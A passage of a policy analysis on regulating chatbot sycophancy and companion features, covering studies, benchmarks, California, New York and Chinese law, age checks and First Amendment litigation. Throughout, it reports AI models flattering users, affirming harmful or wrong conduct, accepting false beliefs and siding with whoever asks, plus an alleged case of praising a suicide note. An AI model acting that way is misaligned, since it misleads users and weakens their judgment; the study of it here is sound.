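In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general asked major AI developers to address this cause. According to the Assembly privacy committee's July 2026 analysis of SB 1119, their requests included teaching the company's sycophancy policy to the people who rate replies, and separating decisions about model safety from revenue. A legislature could require both, but a regulator would struggle to check what thousands of raters had learned, and companies can't train the users who also rate replies by clicking thumbs-up.

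### Four things a rule might target

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that he copied a friend's lab report and got an A. He says that it isn't really cheating, because they did the experiment together, and that he feels sick about it. The chatbot could respond in four different ways that people often call validation.

| Target | Possible reply | What an inspector would compare it with |
|---|---|---|
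| False agreement | "Right, that doesn't count as cheating." | The school's rules |
| Praise | "You're obviously one of the brightest in your class." | What the chatbot knows about his work |
| Endorsement of harmful conduct | "Smart move. Do the same next time." | The likely harm |
| Emotional support | "That sounds like a horrible feeling to carry around." | Nothing, since it makes no claim about what he did |

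There is little reason for a rule to restrict the emotional support, because the user can still conclude that he did wrong. The other three need different tests. Checking the facts can show whether the chatbot agreed with something false, but praise is a matter of degree.

A ban on agreeing with users would miss some of the problem, because a reply can contradict a user and still validate her. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who thinks she did something wrong and is told that she did what was right for her.

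A chatbot can also mislead people without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers with an AI's help. Suppose the rule is "any three rising numbers" and someone guesses "even numbers going up by two." If the AI offers 8, 10, 12 as another example, the example is correct, but it makes her more confident in a wrong guess. People who saw examples drawn at random from the true rule discovered it about five times as often as those who worked with an ordinary chatbot.

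### How often models take the user's side

The California committee relied on the study by Cheng and colleagues, which measures how often models endorse what users do. The researchers gave 11,587 prompts to eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. They used another language model to count the replies that affirmed the user's action.

| Prompts | Number | People affirmed | Models affirmed |
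|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose author the community had judged in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as deception or forging a signature | 6,560 | – | 47% |

On everyday advice, even the least sycophantic model affirmed users at a rate 38 percentage points above the human rate, and the worst was 55 points above it, according to The Decoder. The study's headline finding is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, but this figure appears to be the average of the percentage-point gaps on three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47). On everyday advice, the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did. The committee's analysis applies the 49% to deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior, but the figure covers all three sets.

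The percentages also leave out replies that took no clear side. For the typical model, only 885 advice replies and 1,432 replies about harmful acts took a clear side. If the others were neutral, a model explicitly affirmed a harmful act in roughly a tenth of all replies about such acts (47% of the 22% that took a side), so the rate a legislature hears depends on which replies the researchers count.

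The models are also a generation or more old. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% in a test designed to provoke them. A drafter who wants to put a number in a statute needs new measurements of the models then on sale.

### What one validating conversation does

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had sided against them, then read an AI reply that either affirmed their conduct or agreed with the Reddit consensus. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns.

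| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to apologize or make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The figures compare people who got the validating reply with people who got the critical one. Participants also rated the validating replies better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

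Making the reply warm and human-like did not change either outcome, so a rule that only made the chatbot's tone less warm would leave the effect in place. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made no difference either. The "this is AI" notices in the break rules therefore cannot replace a rule on content.

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to real use. The researchers measured intentions immediately after one conversation and did not check whether participants later apologized. The experiments also compared validation with criticism but had no group that went without advice, so part of the gap may come from the critical replies making people less sure of themselves. None of the participants were children, the group that the American laws protect.

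### Warmth, trust and safety in a crisis

A chatbot can disagree kindly, as the warm critical replies in the experiment did, but building one that does is harder. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to accept a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. An operator that changes its chatbot's tone should therefore test again for false agreement.

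Less validation probably reduces users' trust, at least at first. This matters most in a crisis, because a suicidal user who finds the chatbot cold may close it before seeing a hotline number. But unlimited validation is worse. The committee's analysis describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT praised a 23-year-old Texan's suicide note as a "mission statement."

In October 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5, developed with more than 170 clinicians, that was meant to acknowledge distress without affirming delusions or encouraging emotional reliance on it. The company reported 65–80% fewer undesirable replies in the conversations it targeted. OpenAI ran these tests itself and scored the replies without measuring what happened to users. The results still suggest that a rule against sycophancy is compatible with crisis safety, provided the rule doesn't restrict emotional support.

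### The legal wording compared

California's June 2026 draft of SB 1119 defined a reply as "sycophantic" if it validated a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement." The draft prohibited such a reply as "excessively sycophantic" if it was also likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choice. This second condition came from the definition of dark patterns in California's privacy law.

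With the words "or effect", a prosecutor would not have had to prove intent, and a company's own A/B tests could have shown that flattery raised use. But "preferences or desires" does not clearly cover beliefs, so a chatbot that agreed with a conspiracy theory could have fallen outside the definition. A prosecutor would also have needed the company's data to know whether there was a case.

The enacted version, in the chaptered text on GovBuddy, requires reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context." Anyone with the transcript can apply this test, but it covers much less. A chatbot that tells a 14-year-old she was right to cut off her best friend has not praised her, so the clause probably doesn't apply. Yet Cheng and colleagues measured this behavior in a study that the committee had cited in support of the bill.

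New York's wording changed in the opposite direction. The first draft, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), covered only outputs that put flattery or sycophancy "over the user's safety." The trade group CCIA (2026) objected that nobody could objectively determine when an output did this, and asked the legislature to narrow the wording precisely. The legislature instead removed the comparison with safety. The New York State Senate's final print bans outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" at any point in an interaction, and doesn't define "flattery" or "sycophancy."

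*New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) asks whether "That's a smart question" is now illegal. A court could rule that it isn't, because "flattery" ordinarily means excessive or insincere praise. The attorney general may also issue rules, and could use them to define "flattery" before the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

China's Interim Measures ban excessively catering to users. "Catering" is broader than praise and can include agreeing with a falsehood or going along with a bad plan. "Excessively" allows ordinary kindness, but unlike California's clause, the phrase includes no standard an inspector could use to judge what is excessive.

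| Text | False agreement | Praise | Endorsement of harmful conduct | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1119, June draft | Mostly not covered | Covered if it serves engagement and impairs choice | Same test as praise | Same test as praise |
| SB 1119, enacted | Not covered | Covered if disproportionate | Only under separate clauses, such as the one on self-harm | Allowed, but a separate clause bars encouraging reliance |
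| New York, enacted | Covered as sycophancy | Covered in any amount that counts as flattery | Covered as sycophancy; some harms have their own clauses | Unclear |
| China | Covered if excessive | Covered if excessive | Covered if excessive | Probably allowed |

### "I'm proud of you for telling me that"

Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports a hard case for the New York law from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank. If a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that," the Forum says this could be encouragement or prohibited flattery. The child might, for example, have just disclosed that classmates are bullying him.

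The reply would very likely have been lawful under California's June draft, because one kind sentence does not impair a child's choices, even if the operator had found that such sentences bring children back. Under the enacted clause, its legality would depend on context, since praise is proportionate when a child reports bullying but not when he reports what he had for breakfast. The Chinese ban would probably not apply to a single remark, although it might if the chatbot responded to every message this way.

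In New York, the answer depends on whether the sentence is flattery, and a court could reasonably decide either way. The bigger problem there is that the law separately bans outputs suggesting that the chatbot experiences human emotions, and pride is one. It also bans emotional appeals and any implied personal relationship. SB 1119 has a similar clause covering claims that the chatbot is capable of emotion, and another against encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. The words "for telling me" could count as such encouragement if they reward the child for confiding in software. New York's January draft barred a chatbot from calling itself "I," so it would have prohibited the sentence because of its first word.

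An operator can avoid most of these problems by rewriting the reply: "That was hard to say, and it was right to say it. Is there a teacher or a parent you could tell today?" This version praises the act of speaking up, claims no feelings and directs the child to a person. It should pass every clause in California. In New York, someone could still argue that "it was right to say it" is flattery, which is a good reason to define "flattery".

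### The cost of one bad reply in a thousand

New York's phrase "at any point" matters because chatbots send so many replies. If a chatbot sends 10 million replies a day to minors and to users the operator hasn't established to be adults, and 99.9% of them comply, there are still 10,000 breaches a day. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, so the operator could face up to $250 million in penalties for each day.

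A court is unlikely to impose such a sum, and it may not count violations this way. The law prohibits providing an unsafe "design feature," so an operator could argue that one flawed update is one violation, with a maximum penalty of $25,000. If a court counted each affected child as a violation, and the 10,000 replies had reached 8,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million. According to Brinsa, the Forum considers it uncertain whether a single unexpected output is enough for liability.

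An operator facing this uncertainty might add a filter that blocks suspicious replies. Suppose the filter catches 90% of the flattering replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each day it would stop 9,000 breaches and block 99,900 harmless replies, many of them warm. About eleven of every twelve blocked replies would therefore be harmless. The filter would also miss 1,000 breaches, with a maximum total penalty of $25 million.

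Business groups raised a version of this objection before the bill passed. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected to strict liability for conduct that deceives nobody and to private lawsuits with punitive damages. The final law drops the private lawsuits and leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can ignore isolated replies that break the rule, though operators can't rely on that.

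Liability for a single reply makes sense for some harms. One message that promotes suicide may be enough to justify it. But New York puts an overly generous compliment on the same list as that message, with the same maximum penalty.

### What "reasonable measures" changes

Under California's clause, compliance depends on what the operator did to prevent flattery. An operator that tested for it before release, trained the model to do it less and kept checking afterward has probably complied, even if the model still gives 10,000 flattering replies in a day. An operator that did nothing faces up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, or $40 million if 8,000 children are affected. If the violation was intentional, the maximum for those 8,000 children is $120 million.

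The company's records, including its risk assessment, therefore become the main evidence. If internal testers warned about a model's praise and the company released the model anyway, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update, it would be hard to call the company's measures reasonable.

The weakness is that an operator can document extensive effort and still sell a flattering chatbot. The operator's "measures" might consist mainly of telling the model not to flatter children. Children and parents can sue only over actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it is serious emotional distress, which everyday flattery will rarely cause. Most cases will therefore depend on a public prosecutor having time to read transcripts.

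A legislature could cap the share of flattering replies in a standard test, provided the test measures the right thing. The cap would require a result while keeping the protection for stray replies.

### Benchmarks and the numbers they give

Researchers published several candidates in 2025: ELEPHANT (a team led by Cheng), DarkBench (Kran and colleagues), INTIMA (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite at the AI company Hugging Face) and HumaneBench (the group Building Humane Technology).

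| Benchmark | What it scores | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ELEPHANT | Whether replies protect the user's self-image, for example by validating feelings, avoiding direct criticism or accepting the user's framing | Eleven models did this 45 percentage points more often than people |
| DarkBench | 660 prompts for six dark patterns, including sycophancy | 14 models; some dark pattern in 48% of replies, sycophancy in 13% |
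| INTIMA | 368 prompts about companionship; replies either reinforce it, maintain boundaries or do neither | Reinforcing replies were more common in all four models |
| HumaneBench | 800 scenarios testing respect for the user's wellbeing, attention and autonomy | About two thirds of models became harmful when told to disregard wellbeing |

DarkBench's 13% rate for sycophancy is far below the rates in the Cheng study, partly because the tests define sycophancy differently. A statute that capped it at 20% without naming a test would let operators choose the easiest test. ELEPHANT has another problem as a legal standard, because it counts validating a user's feelings as sycophancy, so an operator could improve its score by making its product less kind to people in distress. INTIMA measures companionship more broadly, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean flattery.

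The HumaneBench result shows that instructions matter as much as the underlying model. Many companion apps license a model and write the character's personality themselves, so a regulator has to test the finished product, with the same instructions it runs with for users. The regulator also has to test long conversations. SYCON-Bench (Hong et al., 2025) counts how many rounds of pushback a model withstands before it gives up its position, which a single-question test can't detect.

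These benchmarks mostly use language models as judges, since people could not read so many replies. Human judges are no perfect standard either. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI's October update agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Raw agreement can also mislead when flattery is rare. If two judges each label 5% of replies as flattery at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). A better measure is Cohen's kappa:

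- *κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

*κ* is zero for the two random judges and one for perfect agreement. If two judges each label half of the replies as flattery and agree on 75% of all replies, *κ* is 0.5, which is weak support for a fine.

### Paired tests as a legal threshold

None of the four benchmarks is ready to serve as a legal limit, but one part of ELEPHANT comes close. ELEPHANT gave models both sides of the same moral conflict, in separate conversations, and asked whether the user was in the wrong. In 48% of cases the models sided with whoever was asking. An inspector could use this test without deciding which party was right, because a chatbot that tells both of them they did nothing wrong has contradicted itself.

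The same method works for other targets. Sharma and colleagues asked chatbots for feedback on identical texts while varying whether the user claimed to like the text or to have written it. If a poem gets more praise when the user claims to have written it, the extra praise is flattery. Testers can measure that extra praise when applying California's phrase "disproportionate to the context." To test for false agreement, they can ask a factual question, object to a correct answer and count how often the chatbot backs down.

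Suppose the limit for siding with both parties is 10%, and a regulator runs 500 pairs. A measured rate of 10% then has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, so the regulator should act only on results above roughly 13%. The pairs have to be new each year, or operators will train on them. A chatbot could also pass by calling every dispute complicated, so the test should include disputes in which one person is plainly at fault and require the chatbot to recognize it.

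Paired tests measure whether a chatbot treats people differently, so a chatbot that praises everyone's poems lavishly would pass. The test also needs some deliberately bad poems. Even then, it doesn't establish that a lower score makes users better off.

### A default for adults

An adult may knowingly ask for encouragement. Someone practicing for a job interview might want a chatbot that builds her confidence, and someone three weeks into giving up alcohol might want to hear every morning that he is doing well. A ban would take this away from them. The American laws mostly avoid the problem by not covering adults, but this also leaves adults who never asked for flattery unprotected.

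Turning validation off by default and letting adults turn it on covers both groups. Leaving it on with an off switch would work badly, because people rarely recognize mild flattery of themselves and so have no reason to look for the switch. Adults who want encouragement will notice that it is missing and can change the setting.

The setting's labels could affect how many people change it. Participants in the Cheng experiments preferred the validating chatbot, so a choice between "supportive" and "critical" would lead most users to turn flattery back on. "More praise" and "less praise" describe the choice more fairly. The setting should change only the amount of praise, because an adult who wants encouragement hasn't asked for false information about, for example, her medication.

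A clause for adults and children might read:

1. A chatbot shall not praise a user, or the user's work, more than it would praise the same conduct or work by someone else. An adult may turn this protection off. The chatbot shall not suggest doing so, and the operator shall describe the setting in neutral words.
2. Outside fiction that the user has requested, a chatbot shall not confirm a false statement of fact or endorse conduct likely to cause serious harm. No setting changes this.
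3. Acknowledging a user's feelings, recognizing that a disclosure was difficult and encouraging a user to seek help do not violate paragraphs 1 or 2.
4. Before each release, an operator shall run the paired tests that the agency prescribes and keep the results within the agency's limits. A single reply that praises too much or confirms a falsehood is not a violation.
5. A single reply that encourages suicide, self-harm or violence is a violation.

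Under paragraph 3, the sentence about being proud would not count as flattery, though a separate rule against claiming emotions could still forbid it. Paragraph 4 does not cover rare but dangerous falsehoods, such as agreeing that a user can safely double a dose. If such a reply also endorses the act, paragraph 2 applies even without a pattern.

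## Deciding who is covered and drafting for challenge in court

From January 1, 2027, a 45-year-old New Yorker who does not prove her age to a chatbot operator will get the version meant for children. Under S9051B, as printed by the New York State Senate, that version may not flatter her, offer an opinion as its own, or use anything she said about her health in an earlier session. To decide whether a law should treat her this way, a drafter must choose which products it covers, which ages it protects, and what happens when a user's age is unknown. American courts will examine the same choices.

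### Companion apps or any assistant

Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* sorts legal definitions by whether they depend on what a system can do, how it behaves, or what its maker intends. Some lonely people might talk every night to a general assistant sold for office work. A capability definition covers this assistant because it can simulate a social relationship. A behavior definition covers it if, for example, it remembers users between sessions and starts emotional conversations. A definition based on intent, as in the proposed federal GUARD Act, probably leaves it out.

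People who use AI for company mostly turn to general assistants, as Kirk and colleagues found, so a definition that leaves those assistants out would miss most of the people concerned. But a broad definition can cover products that nobody is worried about. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that SB 243's definition, which SB 1119 reuses, might capture website chatbots and virtual assistants.

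Exemptions can narrow a broad definition, and the three main laws write them differently:

- China excludes customer service, work assistants and education, according to the tool's purpose.
- California's SB 1119 excludes chatbots that colleges provide only for education and that employers provide only to staff.
- New York exempts customer service, research and technical tools, but only if they are unable to respond on other topics.

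New York's test is the easiest to check. An inspector can tell a bank's chatbot about a breakup, and if it offers comfort, the bank loses the exemption. Under a purpose test, an operator can call a product a study aid even if students mostly confide in it.

Companies also lobby over these clauses. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found an exemption for web applications in several state bills that could have exempted Meta and Google. A legislature can guard against this by checking, before it votes, which of the twenty most used chatbots each proposed exemption would apply to.

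### Whether to protect adults

Adults have the problems these features address. The people who told Chen and Hiniker about AI companions that resisted a breakup were all adults, and so were the phone users who cut their social media time when Allcott and colleagues let them set limits. Covering everyone also removes the need for age checks.

One argument against covering adults is that they may knowingly want what a legislature considers unhealthy. A housebound man may prefer four hours with a chatbot to four hours of television, and nobody proposes to limit how much television he watches. The trials found modest average effects, which are a weak reason to overrule him. There is also something objectionable about a government deciding which attachments are too absorbing for an adult.

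The philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between soft and hard paternalism narrows the disagreement. Soft paternalism protects people from choices that are not really theirs, because someone deceived them or they could not stop. Hard paternalism overrides a choice that a person made freely and with full information. An exit button is barely paternalistic, a default that an adult can change is soft, and a fixed two-hour cap is hard. Letting adults switch a protection off within a minute greatly weakens the objection that a legislature will call any choice it dislikes involuntary.

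This favors two tiers of requirements. Exit controls, usage notices, limits that users set themselves, and a non-validation default that users can change would apply to everyone, without an age check. Locked time limits and restrictions on memory would apply only to children, and only these two requirements would make an operator find out who is a child.

### When the operator does not know

| Trigger for child protections | Where | A user of unknown age gets |
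|---|---|---|
| Operator knows the user is a minor | SB 243 | The adult version |
| Operator knows or has reason to know | Most other state laws | The adult version, unless something suggests a child |
| Operator must estimate age by reasonable methods | Colorado; Georgia where the risk of sexual content justifies it | Whatever the estimate indicates |
| Operator determines age or protects everyone | SB 1119 | The child protections, if the operator chooses to protect everyone |
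| Operator protects users until it establishes that they are adults | New York's S9051B | The restricted version |

The middle rows follow the survey of state laws by Tobey and colleagues. A rule that applies only when an operator has actual knowledge that a user is a child gives the operator a reason not to ask users' ages. It also doesn't protect a child who never mentions school or otherwise reveals their age.

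Under SB 1119, according to the chaptered text on GovBuddy, an operator can request a user's age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store. If that fails, it relies on an age determination under California's 2024 law on addictive feeds. An operator that then turns children away is exempt from most of the other duties, but it must publish how it checks ages.

Under the second route, the operator applies the child protections to all users. The locked settings stay in place unless the operator has actual knowledge that a user is an adult, so a 45-year-old would be limited to two hours a day until she established her age. Read literally, the text lifts only those settings for known adults, so the duties to prevent flattery and simulated romance would still apply to her even then. A romantic companion app therefore has little choice but to determine users' ages, while a homework helper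 could accept the second route.

New York sets no time limit for unverified users but restricts their conversations much more. If a user mentions on Monday that she has diabetes, the chatbot is not allowed to use that information when she asks for a recipe on Tuesday. All the restrictions end once the operator establishes that she is an adult.

### What age checks cost

Suppose an app has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. Its software estimates age from a selfie, and it wrongly flags 10% of adults as possible minors and wrongly classifies 5% of minors as adults. The restricted version would then have 95,000 minors and 90,000 adults, and the other 5,000 minors would get the adult version. A stricter cutoff would catch more of those 5,000, but more adults would have to show ID. When the US standards agency NIST tested six age-estimation programs in 2024, accuracy also varied with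 sex and region of birth.

ID documents are a more accurate check of age than selfies, but a leak of them is more dangerous. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, collected to review disputes about age. If a leak linked someone's ID to their companion account, it could reveal that their marriage was in trouble or that they had attempted suicide. In its challenge to a Nebraska law, the trade group NetChoice, whose members include Meta and YouTube, argues that people should not have to surrender digital identification to reach lawful speech, and that collecting it creates security risks.

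New York's statute requires operators to offer more than one method of checking age, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must delete the information used for the check immediately afterward, unless another law requires them to keep it. They may accept a user's word that she is a minor, but need more than her word that she is an adult.

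California's age bracket reveals less because the operator never sees a document. But the bracket comes from what someone entered when setting up the device, so a child on a parent's tablet will look like an adult. Utah's stricter version requires app stores to verify ages. An industry association sued over it in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Utah's App Store Age Gate Law Hit With First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026).

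### Users who go elsewhere

Displacement is the movement of users from regulated products to unregulated ones. Someone who dislikes a restricted companion can open an offshore app in a browser, or download an open-weight model and run it at home, with no operator to regulate. No one appears to have published an estimate of how many chatbot users do either after a restriction, so the evidence has to come from other products.

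The closest study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), compared Google searches in American states that required age checks for pornography with searches in states that did not. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for its main noncompliant rival rose by 48% and those for software that disguises a user's location rose by 24%. The study did not measure visits to the sites, and its data cannot separate children from adults who did not want to show an ID.

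Gambling regulators have tried to measure displacement to unlicensed sites directly. The Netherlands tightened its rules on monthly deposits in October 2024. In 2025, the Dutch regulator estimated that roughly nine in ten online players used licensed sites, but that those sites took only about half the money. If so, each player on unlicensed sites lost about nine times as much as each player on licensed ones. The people a limit is meant to protect may therefore be the most likely to leave licensed sites. In Britain, a 2024 report for the industry's own trade body estimated stakes on unlicensed sites at up to £4.3 billion a year.

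Both estimates are weak. Unlicensed sites publish no financial accounts, so researchers infer revenue from web traffic or surveys. Many players also use both licensed and unlicensed sites. The Dutch tax on gambling rose in January 2025, which may have forced licensed sites to make less attractive offers. The British trade body benefits from a large figure because it opposes stricter rules.

A simple calculation shows how much displacement a chatbot law could tolerate. Let the law reduce harm by a share *r* for users who stay, and let unregulated products be *m* times as harmful as the old regulated ones. The law reduces total harm as long as the share of users who leave is below:

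- *r*/(*r* + *m* − 1)

If the law cuts harm by 20% and the alternatives are twice as harmful, up to one user in six can switch to them before total harm rises. If it cuts harm by only 5%, fewer than one in twenty can switch. Both calculations assume that those who leave are average users, and the Dutch figures suggest they are not. An exit button gives nobody a reason to leave, so displacement is mainly an argument against harsh limits and intrusive age checks.

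### Whether a chatbot's reply is speech

Character.AI filed the first motion to dismiss a chatbot injury suit, arguing that the First Amendment barred the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Sewell Setzer's mother had brought the suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider the First Amendment question.

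A drafter should plan for courts to treat a model's replies as speech. Developers deliberately shape how a model talks, and the user's right to receive ideas does not obviously depend on who wrote them. One can reasonably argue that nobody speaks when a model produces a sentence that no person chose, but a law that survives a challenge if replies count as speech will also survive if they don't.

Courts then ask whether the rule depends on the content of speech. A content-based rule faces strict scrutiny, which few laws pass because it requires the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. If the rule is content-neutral, it faces intermediate scrutiny and must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

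### Feeds, time limits and warnings

In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled on the state's law against addictive feeds. JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025) reports that a requirement to make minors' accounts private by default passed intermediate scrutiny. The court also left in place the parental consent requirement for personalized feeds and found that the definition of "addictive feeds" was not content based, according to Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice LLC v. Bonta*. But it blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default, which it considered content based (Particle News' *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds California Law Curbing 'Addictive' Social Media Feeds*). The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, and Meta and others later brought new suits over the feed limits.

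Virginia's one-hour limit, the law most similar to SB 1119's time limits, fared worse in court. On February 27, 2026, Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles barred the state from enforcing it against NetChoice's members. Several steps in her reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) matter for chatbots.

The limit was content based because whether it applied depended on subject matter. The statute exempted services that consist mainly of news, sports, entertainment or shopping. A child could therefore watch an hour and a half of religious programming on a streaming service, but not a church service of the same length on YouTube. NetChoice conceded that Virginia had an interest in protecting children, and Giles found that interest compelling. But she saw less restrictive means, such as teaching parents to use existing controls, and thought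 the law would probably fail intermediate scrutiny too.

She also rejected the defense that parents could change the limit. She wrote that a state may enforce a restriction a parent has chosen, but may not impose its own and make parents override it. SB 1119 imposes a limit that parents have to override for all users under 18, and it locks the limit if no parent is linked.

In August 2026, the Fourth Circuit voted 2–1 to keep the injunction against Virginia's law in place during the state's appeal (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits*). The court heard the appeal in October but had not yet decided it. At the hearing, one judge said the law had a "big brother atmosphere" (Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*).

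Other appeals courts have sided more with states. The Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' access to social media in June 2026. In October the Eleventh Circuit rejected a challenge to Georgia's law for under-16s (Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026)) and let Florida enforce its own. In the Florida case, the court said that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected," a sign that the law did not favor a viewpoint (MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026)). None of these rulings binds the courts that would hear a case about New York's law, and only the Ninth Circuit's binds federal courts in California.

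Warnings raise a separate problem because they force a company to speak. A federal court blocked Colorado's social media warning for minors in 2025, and the state appealed. NetChoice (2026) cites that decision in its suit against a similar Minnesota law. On November 13, 2026, the group also sued over New York's social media warnings. Foster (2026) writes in *NetChoice Sues New York* that these warnings force services to act as the state's mouthpiece.

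A requirement to show a chatbot usage notice is easier to defend if the notice states only facts. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been more lenient in reviewing requirements that companies disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about their own services. "You have chatted for two hours" fits that description. A warning that "Long chats may damage your mental health" is harder to defend because the operator may dispute it, and the evidence on chatbots is too mixed to call it uncontroversial.

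### Age checks after *Paxton*

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic sites to verify users' ages. The Court reasoned that minors have no right to material that is obscene for them, so the state could require proof of age. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the requirement burdened adults only incidentally. The ban on sexually explicit chatbot output for minors in New York's S9051B fits this reasoning well. The reasoning doesn't extend to the rest of the bill, which covers speech that teenagers have a right to hear, such as a compliment or an opinion about a film.

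Lower courts disagree about how far *Paxton* reaches. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a critic of the decision, argues that its approval of age verification is spreading well beyond pornography, citing the Ohio ruling as an example (Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*). Giles, by contrast, counted Virginia's age check as a burden on every adult who wanted to use social media. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit declined, on the record before it, to find another California age-estimation duty invalid on its face (Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026)). That decision leaves room for a later challenge with better evidence of the burdens the checks impose.

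As of early December, no one appears to have sued over S9051B, SB 1119 or the other 2026 chatbot laws. Operators may be waiting for the laws to take effect. The nearest case is NetChoice's November challenge to New York's SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). S9051B borrows its age-check methods from that act. If a court blocked those methods, S9051B's own standard for reasonable age assurance would apply, but an opponent could challenge it on the same grounds.

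### Federal preemption

Congress can override state chatbot laws by statute, but had not done so by early December 2026. President Trump has warned states against regulating AI, the Associated Press notes. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that existing federal law or the Constitution forbids the state law.

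The order also called for a bill that would preempt state AI laws but spare lawful child safety protections. Rules for adults therefore face more political risk than rules for children. New York's law is a mixed case because it protects minors by restricting adults who have not established their age. A legislature that wants to cover both groups could put them in separate articles, so that one can remain in force if the other is struck down or preempted.

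Operators may also cite Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. A chatbot writes its own replies, so the defense looks weak. In its Virginia complaint, NetChoice also argued that the state was violating the Commerce Clause by regulating activity outside its borders. Giles did not need to decide that point. New York's statute reduces the risk of a Commerce Clause challenge by excluding users who are physically outside the state.

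### Legal exposure, feature by feature

The list below ranks the features from most to least likely to survive a court challenge. The ranking is a judgment based on social media cases, and a single Supreme Court decision could change it.

| Feature | Likely objection | Exposure | Safer draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit and cancellation controls | Hardly any; the rule ignores what the chatbot says | Very low | Require the function and allow equivalent labels |
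| Push notifications off by default | Limits how the app reaches users | Low | Treat all notifications alike, whatever their subject |
| Usage notice | Compelled speech | Low if factual | Give minutes used, with no health warning |
| Age check for the whole service | Burdens adults' access | Moderate to high | Check age only for features closed to children |
| Ban on pleading at exit | Depends on the words | Moderate to high | Require silence after an exit command; ban pleading only during cancellation |
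| State-set time limit for minors | Blocks lawful speech until a parent acts | High | Have the parent choose a limit at sign-up |
| Ban on flattery | Depends on the words, and the term is vague | High | A default that adults can change, with a defined test |
| Ban on expressing opinions | Suppresses lawful views, harmful or not | Very high | Ban false claims to be human or a licensed professional |

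New York's clause on opinions covers any output framed as the chatbot's personal opinion. "I think *Hamlet* is better than *Macbeth*" would apparently violate it, while "Many critics prefer *Hamlet*" would not. The state's strongest interest is in keeping children from mistaking software for a person, and a ban on deception achieves most of that without barring literary criticism. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the law's broad or undefined categories make it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins.

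The legally safer time limit follows Giles's distinction. The operator would ask a parent to choose a daily limit, or none, before the child's first session, and the state would enforce that choice. This gives up the main advantage of SB 1119's lock, which protects children whose parents never respond. A legislature that wants to keep that protection could enact the state-set limit and provide that the parent's choice applies if a court blocks the state's limit.

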